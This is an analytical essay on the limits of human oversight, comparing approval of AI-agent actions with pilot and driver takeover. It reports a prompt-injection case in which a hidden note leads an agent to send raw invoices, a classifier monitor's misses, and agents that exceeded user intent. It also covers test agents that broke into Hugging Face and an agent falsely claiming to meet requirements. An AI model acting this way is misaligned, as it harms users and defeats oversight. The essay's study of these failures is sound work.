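A driver who looks up from a phone can see a stopped lorry, but an agent's mistake is usually somewhere in a long record of commands, file contents and explanations, and no single step may reveal it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user allows messages to the auditor and the file has an ordinary name. To spot the problem, the user would have to know how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

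AI agents have a big advantage over self-driving cars because they can usually wait for a person to respond. If an agent asks whether to delete a folder and nobody answers for an hour, the folder is still there. Mistakes are often reversible too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model, Claude, to classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, and estimated that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would average four irreversible ones, so they aren't rare over a long task. Waiting can also do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave it unusable, and one defending a network against an attack can't pause until somebody is available.

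"Human oversight" covers four jobs, and most of the evidence on agents so far is about one of them, approving each action.

### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* means that people who receive many permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both called it a core vulnerability in their replies to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued in its reply that human reviewers should see only the higher-impact or uncertain actions.

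Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show whether they catch dangerous requests, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of all requests. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But people can reject a plan because they want the job done differently, so the rejections don't show whether they notice danger.

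People's efforts to avoid approval requests are more telling. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

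### Anthropic's test of people against a classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. In this mode a second AI model, the *classifier*, checks the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocks those it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. To justify the change, Anthropic published an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

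A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then gave the classifier the same commands.

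The published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers rarely caught what the classifier missed. As the "classifier allowed" column shows, they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of those it blocked. Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

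Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but testers who got through 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start. Fresh testers already missed about 83 per cent, so fatigue can't be the main problem. Either they weren't reading the requests or they didn't recognise the danger.

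The company that ran the experiment sells the product. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so a developer at work might be more careful. But they knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have helped them. Only very large biases could explain the whole gap between 14 and 89 per cent. However, the comparison is with people clicking through requests in the usual way, so it doesn't show how a careful reviewer with plenty of time would do.

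Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for either side, which matters because a program that blocked every command would have caught 100 per cent. The best available figures are for an earlier version of the classifier, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, after which the agent could look for another way to do the job. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier was arguably a step backwards for somebody who carefully checks every action, and said it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

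Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

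If attention runs out, sending people more requests can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument by comparing a guard program that forwards five actions a day to a person with one that forwards five hundred. The second sounds safer, but its routine requests use up the attention that the dangerous one needs. The testers' results give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If a program forwards everything, and the person catches 5 per cent of the dangerous actions late in the session, then 5 per cent is the overall catch rate. If it forwards only the few most suspicious actions and a fresh person catches 17 per cent of the dangerous ones among them, it does better as long as it forwards at least

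0.05 / 0.17 ≈ 29 per cent

of all the dangerous actions. A program could therefore overlook 70 per cent of the danger and still come out slightly ahead of one that asks about everything. Both would be terrible, of course.

### Can a better request help?

If people approve dangerous actions because the requests are uninformative, designers could improve the requests. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers in four groups of 20. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

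| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

For the invoice file, the last version shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the proposed action would send it to the auditor. The same screen shows the user's original restriction, but the person has to judge whether the action breaks it.

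Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the extra benefit of arranging it is uncertain. After adjustment, people who saw the arranged information approved about 8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

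Better requests also take longer to read. At the median times, 100 requests a day would take about 55 minutes with the best version and 27 minutes with the short description. A programmer who already skips the short requests may not want to spend twice as long reading better ones. And when half the requests are unsafe, people soon learn to look for unsafe ones, whereas a real user might see hundreds of harmless requests in a row, so the figure of 24 per cent is probably optimistic.

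People could also decide once, in advance, what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without professional software backgrounds, who supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, and another had an AI model review the actions. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

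The rules gave the weakest protection, blocking 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than approving each action did and 14.5 points less than automatic review did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, 148 went through, 133 of them after a participant approved them.

These results imply that the people who had to approve each action blocked roughly 60 per cent of the overreach, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 requests, about everyday matters. The two experiments tested different dangers, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but people evidently have no fixed catch rate that a safety case could use from either experiment.

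### Checking the work afterwards

A person can let the agent finish and then check the result, instead of approving steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach with a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants gave the agent three set tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. In another task, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a restaurant order, but the browser showed two.

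The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. Participants recognised only 39 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65 per cent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a wrong price.

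For the third study, the researchers built a new display organised around requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence, and compared it with the ordinary record. Participants judged 77 per cent of answers correctly with the new display and 73 per cent with the ordinary record, which is not a meaningful difference. Judging by the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. They found errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record.

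Each study had 12 people, so all these differences are imprecise. The new display also had a realistic flaw. It repeated the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick for a requirement that the agent falsely claimed to have met. An overseer who relies on the agent's description of its work has no independent way to check that work, like the Patriot crew who relied on their own system's classification.

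### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People who have used an agent for months tend to stop approving each step. In the February 2026 usage study, Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, a share that rose to over 40 per cent by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

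Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving actions to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. That is plausible and, if correct, means the August figures on approvals make human oversight look worse than it is. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People also interrupt for reasons other than safety. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study counts how often people stepped in, but not how many mistakes they let through.

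A person can realistically watch an AI agent's median turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns exceeded 45 minutes, and a person who watches text scroll past for that long has the usual trouble staying vigilant. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people set limits beforehand, follow the work as it happens or review it later, depending on risk, trust and time pressure.

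Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This resembles a takeover request from a car, except that the person can usually take as long as they like to answer. Like the car, an agent can ask for help only with problems it recognises. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

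Claude Code's auto mode also hands control back to the user, returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user, who probably hasn't been following the session, then has to judge requests from an agent that has just tried several actions the classifier blocked as dangerous.

This experience comes mainly from programming, which is unusually easy to supervise because people can test code and undo changes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) suggests that a narrow programming agent with tests and a record of every change may be easier to verify than a stronger model that operates somebody's account through the screen.

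### The Hugging Face intrusion

Zhu and Cai also warn that having a takeover button doesn't prove that people have effective control. A button doesn't help people who don't know they need to press it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

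| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them. |

Hugging Face knew of the attack by 16 July at the latest. OpenAI, which controlled the agents, did not connect the attack with them until nine days after it began and a week after it ended. This was a failure of the first of the five conditions for a successful takeover, noticing the problem. Faster reactions or better controls would have made no difference until somebody at OpenAI knew there was something to stop.

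Human takeover also presumes a system that does not work against it.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". People lose practice at the work they delegate, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. Approving request after request also encourages quick, habitual decisions, and people don't easily switch to careful thinking in the middle of a task.

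AI agents may add a feedback loop that Bainbridge's chemical plants didn't have. Companies use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing it, which would make the next bad request even easier to approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility.

The argument combines a decline within one session, for which Anthropic's testers provide fairly direct evidence, with a loss of skill over months of overseeing agents, which is more speculative. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues draw on research about other kinds of automation, people's own reports, and early studies of other uses of AI, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. This evidence falls well short of showing that programmers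 get worse at spotting dangerous commands. The rising interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users is weak evidence against such a loss.

Lapses in attention and loss of skill need different remedies, because a break may restore attention but can't restore a skill. To protect attention, Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and grouping related actions so that a person reviews a complete piece of work at once. To maintain skills, they recommend that people regularly do the underlying job without AI. They also recommend that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that nobody who benefits from a quick approval be given the job of oversight.

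One proposal is for organisations to measure oversight by planting known errors in the agent's work and checking whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its swapped commands. A reviewer who misses them would get a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues admit that some ways of monitoring reviewers amount to workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance. Users may also dislike anything that slows them down.

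Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise during a long plan. They also expect agents to improve faster than people can adjust to them. These arguments show that supervising agents is harder than checking search results, but not that people can't learn to do it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools could help, but they argue that no display can fix exhaustion or put a qualified person in the job.

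### What the law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include systems that screen job applicants. Most programming agents would probably fall outside it. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

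- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

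None of this applies yet. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists and August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 is better than simply requiring a human in the loop. It gives designers duties, requires a safe state as well as a stop button, and accounts for people's tendency to trust machines too much. However, it doesn't specify how many of a system's errors the overseer must catch. Awareness of automation bias is probably also a weak defence, because urging watchers to be especially attentive didn't help them in Mackworth's radar research. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether overseers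 can realistically do what is required of them at each decision.

Ben Green, who researches algorithms in government, made a broader case against such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they rested on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thought the evidence suggested that they can't. He also thought the policies did harm by creating a false sense of security. A government agency could justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that an official would check its output, and the agency and the vendor could then avoid responsibility when the official failed to do so.

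Green wanted to require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process. Alexander and colleagues ask something similar of engineers who use a person as a safety function.

Green's evidence concerned algorithms that advise officials, and an agent that can wait for approval and undo most of its actions is in some ways easier to oversee. People may also want a human decision-maker for reasons other than catching errors, such as having somebody to appeal to. But Green's test would be hard to meet with an ordinary permission request, because a company relying on one would have to show how often its users stop a dangerous action. In the largest experiment so far, people did so about one time in seven.

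## When does human takeover work, and what improves it?

Airline pilots are the best argument for a human fallback. They deal with faulty equipment every day and almost always land safely, whereas Anthropic's testers approved about six out of seven dangerous commands. Engineers can write procedures only for failures they have thought of, but crews have repeatedly landed aircraft with failures that no procedure covered. A system that replaced pilots would have to cope with such failures too, even though nobody has a complete list of them.

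### Rescues that nobody counts

The aviation industry studies flights that went wrong but collects little data on how crews keep the others safe. Investigators may spend years on a crash, but when a pilot spots a wrong altitude and corrects it, usually nobody writes it down. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) compares this with a problem from the Second World War, when the missing data was on the aircraft that were lost. The Allies planned to armour their bombers where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the other places needed the armour, because aircraft hit there had not come back.

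Holbrook and colleagues criticise Uber for overlooking this gap when it cited the record of pilot error in 2016 to argue that air taxis should become fully autonomous as quickly as possible.

The best data on ordinary flights comes from a 2013 report by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, in which regulators, industry and researchers reviewed how crews use automation. The report drew on records from trained observers on 9,155 normal flights worldwide. They noted an equipment malfunction as a threat on 20 per cent of the flights and bad weather on almost 60 per cent. Only one flight in ten went as originally planned. The group also reviewed 20 major incidents, in which crews prevented an accident, and 26 accidents. Malfunctions featured in more than half of the incidents and 15 per cent of the accidents.

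In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook (2019) used the 20 per cent figure in a thought experiment. Between 2007 and 2016, jets made 244 million departures worldwide and had 388 accidents. Estimates of the share of accidents involving human error range from 70 to 80 per cent, and Holbrook assumed 80 per cent.

Flights on which a crew managed a malfunction: 20% of 244 million ≈ 48.8 million

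Accidents involving human error: 80% of 388 ≈ 310

Ratio: 48.8 million / 310 ≈ 157,000

*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), a NASA team's article in the magazine of ALPA, a pilots' union, concludes that pilots intervened to keep a flight safe 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. That ratio is far too high, because the observers noted that a malfunction posed a threat, not that the aircraft would have crashed without a pilot, and many malfunctions are minor.

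The number is more useful as a break-even point. Pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to if more than one in 157,000 of these malfunctions would have ended in an accident without them, which seems very likely. If the rate were one in 10,000, pilots would have prevented about 4,900 accidents in the decade, or 16 for each one involving human error. But that rate is a guess. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, which describes a joint simulator experiment by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), acknowledges that there is little or no quantitative data on how many accidents crews prevent.

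Even frequent successful takeovers wouldn't show that people are a better fallback than a machine built for the job. Today's airliners are designed to rely on pilots, so removing the pilots from one would be dangerous however good automation could become. An airliner designed to fly without pilots would have other backups.

### Qantas 32 and US Airways 1549

Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, examine 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. One was Qantas 32, an Airbus A380 flight from Singapore to Sydney on 4 November 2010. Four minutes after takeoff, the crew heard two bangs. One of the four engines had burst. The debris damaged the left wing and the fuel system, knocked out one hydraulic system and the antilock brakes, and impaired the controls of another engine. The aircraft's monitoring system,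 which lists faults and the steps for handling them, displayed 137 alerts.

The aircraft could still fly and had plenty of fuel, so the crew circled near the airport while they worked out what was wrong. Five pilots were in the cockpit, two of them there to carry out checks, so the captain could concentrate on flying and managing the aircraft while the others worked through the procedures. This took about 50 minutes. They discussed what each procedure would do before carrying it out. The second officer went into the cabin and saw fuel leaking from the left wing. The crew no longer trusted the fuel system, so they decided to stop moving fuel between the wings.

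The aircraft was 50 tons over its maximum landing weight, and the landing software could not calculate a stopping distance. The crew knew the runway was dry, so they removed the software's assumption that it was wet. The software then calculated that they could stop with 330 feet (100 metres) to spare. The captain set equal thrust on the two outer engines and controlled the speed with the remaining inner one. The autopilot disconnected twice during the approach, the second time at about 800 feet, and the captain landed by hand. None of the 469 people aboard reported an injury.

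The crew of US Airways flight 1549 had far less time. On 15 January 2009, their Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and both engines lost almost all thrust. The captain took the controls from the first officer and started the auxiliary power unit to keep the electrical systems running. He landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the collision, and all 155 people aboard survived.

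The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that landing on the Hudson River gave those aboard US Airways Flight 1549 the best chance of survival. In its simulator tests, pilots who turned back immediately reached LaGuardia in 7 of 13 attempts. A pilot who first waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand the situation and decide, crashed.

| | Qantas 32 | US Airways 1549 |
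| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Two bangs and a flood of alerts | The crew saw the birds and felt the engines lose thrust |
| Understanding | Incomplete at first, then built up by five pilots | Clear within seconds |
| Skill | Long experience, applied to a combination of faults no checklist covered | Gliding, which pilots learn early, and a water landing, which they rarely practise |
| Time | Ample | About three and a half minutes |
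| Controls | Damaged but sufficient | Working |
| Help from automation | Autopilot for most of the flight, lists of faults and procedures, landing software | Protection against stalling |

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group cites flight 1549 as an example of automation contributing to safety, although the plane's stall protection is easy to overlook in a story about a skilled pilot. The Air France 447 crew had lost the same kind of protection.

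### What successful takeovers have in common

The crew of flight 1549 had little time, but they knew almost immediately what was wrong and could respond with skills they already had. The same was true of British Airways flight 38, which Sarter and colleagues also analyse. In 2008, less than a minute before it was due to land at London Heathrow, the Boeing 777 began to lose thrust in both engines. The captain reduced the flap setting to stretch the glide, and the aircraft came down about 330 metres short of the runway without any deaths. When the problem is obscure, as it was on Qantas 32, the crew need a stable aircraft and enough time to investigate.

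Another of their cases, Qantas flight 72, resembles the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. In 2008 a faulty unit sent false angle-of-attack readings to an Airbus A330's flight computers, and a software defect made the computers push the nose down. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, and the pilots returned it to cruising altitude within 20 seconds. A few minutes later they recovered from a second drop, of 400 feet. The drops seriously injured 12 people, but nobody died. The Qantas crew had to overcome the automation twice, at 37,000 feet, while the Lion Air crew had to do it more than 20 times at about 5,000 feet.

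Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, compared both Qantas flights and flight 1549 with the two MAX accidents. They concluded that experienced crews made well-timed, effective decisions and that time pressure and heavy workload affect how crews respond. They describe their observations as somewhat speculative, and FAA staff picked the five cases. The 14 accidents have a similar problem, because Sarter and colleagues selected them for their good outcomes, which excludes any crew that did everything right and still crashed.

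Pilots with plenty of time and a flyable aircraft can still make a problem worse, as an Air Transat crew did over the Atlantic in 2001. A fuel line in the right engine had cracked. More than an hour before the first engine stopped, the crew saw odd oil readings that neither they nor the airline's engineers could explain. Half an hour later, a warning showed that the right wing held too little fuel, and the crew moved fuel across from the left wing, which fed the leak. They turned towards the Azores after finding that more than 14,000 pounds of fuel were missing, but both engines stopped before they got there. They glided 75 miles and landed safely. They could reach the airport partly because air traffic control had earlier moved them to a route 60 miles further south.

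Conditions were even more favourable on United Airlines flight 173. In December 1978 a DC-8 with three experienced crew members circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while they dealt with a landing-gear problem and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. The weather was good, the aircraft was under control and the airport was close. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 people. The Safety Board blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and to act on his crew's remarks about it. It also criticised the first officer and flight engineer for not making their concern clear enough.

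The crew had noticed and understood the landing-gear fault, but another danger developed during the extra time. Chandra and colleagues found in pilots' incident reports that it is hard to decide when to stop troubleshooting and start planning to land somewhere else. On Qantas 32, the captain kept track of the whole aircraft while others dealt with the faults. Accidents like United 173 led airlines to train crews to share work and speak up, because an extra person in the cockpit helps only if the others listen.

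### What happens with only one pilot at the controls?

Airlines and manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot stays at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps, and both are present for take-off and landing. This would cut costs and allow longer flights. The sleeping pilot would be the awake pilot's fallback.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of having one pilot fly alone. As part of that study, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reported simulator experiments on workload, situation awareness and decision-making, in normal flight and when something failed. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, the study could not sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. This does not mean the study showed it to be dangerous.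 The main unresolved problems were detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physiological needs such as using the toilet. Workload was not on that list, though a pilot flying alone has nobody to share the work with in an emergency.

A common medical standard for airline pilots, the "1 per cent rule", shows how much the present system relies on the second pilot. It accepts a risk of sudden incapacitation of up to 1 per cent a year:

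0.01 / 8,760 hours ≈ 1.1 incapacitations per million hours

The rule assumes that about a tenth of flying time is so critical that a collapse could cause a crash, and that the other pilot would fail to take over in one of 100 such cases. The risk of a fatal accident is then about

1.1 per million × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1 per billion hours

The factor of 0.01 is reasonable only if a second pilot is awake and at the controls. If airlines flew ten million hours a year with one pilot asleep, and every pilot had the maximum permitted risk of incapacitation, about 11 pilots a year would become incapacitated while alone at the controls. The autopilot would probably keep the aircraft level, but somebody or something would have to detect the problem and wake the other pilot. ALPA's *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) summarises a medical paper which concluded that suitable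 sensors were either unavailable or not reliable enough. ALPA campaigns to keep two pilots in the cockpit, but EASA also treats incapacity monitoring as unresolved.

A pilot who has just woken up also needs time to become fully alert. The Air France 447 captain returned from his break after the aircraft had stalled. Someone roused from deep sleep would probably arrive later and think less clearly. According to the medical paper, research on today's long flights, which carry extra pilots, also can't predict how monotony would affect a pilot sitting alone. EASA wants better cockpit technology and more research before it explores the arrangement further.

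### Showing what the automation can't do

People can take over sooner if they can see that the automation is having difficulty. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 drivers use an automated car in a snowy simulation. Some had a display that continuously showed how well the car could drive itself. On average, these drivers took control faster when necessary than those without the display, even though they spent more time looking away from the road.

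*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) found a similar benefit among flight instructors using a decision aid for ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's changing level of confidence had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a wrong decision than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

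These displays help people notice and understand a problem, as better permission requests helped people overseeing AI agents. An early warning also gives them more time to respond. The displays don't help a driver or pilot who lacks the skill to take over, and they can't show a fault the system doesn't detect. On Qantas 72, a confidence display based on the false readings might well have shown that everything was fine.

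The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that crews could announce and cross-check every mode correctly and still become confused. The crews who avoided confusion anticipated what a mode would do to the flight path. A display that shows the path ahead is therefore probably more useful than a more prominent mode label.

### Practising surprises and manual flying

Pilots usually know which failures are coming in a simulator check. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues tested whether this matters by training 20 pilots to handle problems controlling an aircraft. Ten practised the failures predictably, and the other ten practised the same failures with variation and unpredictability. The second group took longer to identify failures during training, but understood and performed better when both groups then faced a surprising situation that required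 what they had learned.

This training improves understanding and skill and may help pilots reach the right explanation sooner, but it can't make a hidden failure visible. The study was small and tested pilots soon after training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last through a year of uneventful flights. Landman and colleagues later tested a short routine for dealing with surprise, in which pilots calm down, observe, outline the problem and then lead. It improved their decisions but made their immediate responses worse. A crew in the position of Qantas 32 could accept that trade-off, but a crew whose aircraft is about to stall may need to respond well immediately.

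Pilots maintain their manual flying skill mainly through regular practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach in a simulator. Recent practice mattered more to their performance than total flying experience. But pilots who fly by hand more often also fly different routes and aircraft, so an airline can't use the comparison to determine how many manual landings a month are enough.

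The working group recommended giving pilots opportunities for manual flying. Investigators had identified manual handling errors in over 60 per cent of the accidents the group reviewed, though it had chosen accidents that involved control of the flight path. Airlines told the group they worried that pilots' skills were fading, but few had direct evidence because they didn't usually measure those skills. Some trainers thought the standard exercises were too familiar to reveal a pilot's real ability. Practice should also include navigating and diagnosing faults without the usual aids, since Casner and colleagues found that those mental skills had faded more than aircraft handling.

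### Watching whether the driver is watching

A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone or has closed their eyes, and the car can then sound a warning. Such a warning might have prompted the Uber operator in Tempe to look up earlier. The same information could help a car adjust how much time it gives the driver to take over, or stop while it still can if the driver is asleep.

But drivers can look at a hazard and still fail to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put 106 drivers on a test track with automation that worked very well but required supervision. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a large bag. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits and their duty to intervene, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even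 so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking straight at the object.

Many of these drivers had expected the car to deal with the hazard. A camera therefore helps with the first condition, noticing the problem, but it can't ensure that drivers understand they need to act. It also can't restore their skill or give them more time when the car detects an obstacle late. A manufacturer that counts attentive-looking drivers as reliable fallbacks would overestimate them. In this experiment, more than a quarter of the drivers would have passed the camera's test and still crashed.

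### Keeping the person involved

Designers can give a driver or pilot part of the task, instead of trying to correct them after they have lost track of what the system is doing. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used a flight simulation much like the one in the complacency experiments. In the first 40 minutes, people detected few of the automation's failures. Some participants then did the automated task themselves for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures once it was automated again. This directly supports Bainbridge's advice on regular manual control.

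Keeping people involved could help with noticing, understanding and skill at the same time. In the toy model from the beginning, an excellent alarm hardly helped drivers who were out of the loop, whereas increasing the share of time that drivers follow the traffic from 75 to 85 per cent would raise the overall success rate from 58 to about 66 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the advantage of keeping drivers involved comes from improving several conditions together.

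The experiment measured whether people detected failures, not whether they could control a real vehicle afterwards. Keeping people involved doesn't give them more time if they have only two seconds to take over, nor does it repair a broken control, and people busy with one part of a task may neglect another. Keeping them involved also gives up some of the benefit of automation. Many drivers would switch off or refuse to buy a system that regularly made them drive on an easy road, and each return to manual control is a takeover that can go wrong.

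## How intelligent must the system be?

Manual practice, confidence displays and surprise training all aim to keep a person ready to take over when the machine can't continue. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman wanted to change the machine instead. He blamed much of the trouble on automation of intermediate intelligence, and in *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) he argued that engineers should make such equipment either less intelligent or more so.

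### Norman's argument and his cases

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Automatic equipment works well in normal conditions, so people hand the task over to it.
2. It can't handle every abnormality, so a person must stay available.
3. People can step in competently only if they have had continual feedback about what the equipment is doing.
4. The equipment isn't intelligent enough to give that feedback as a human colleague would.
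5. The person therefore learns of the trouble only when the equipment reaches its limit, which leaves little time to work out the cause.

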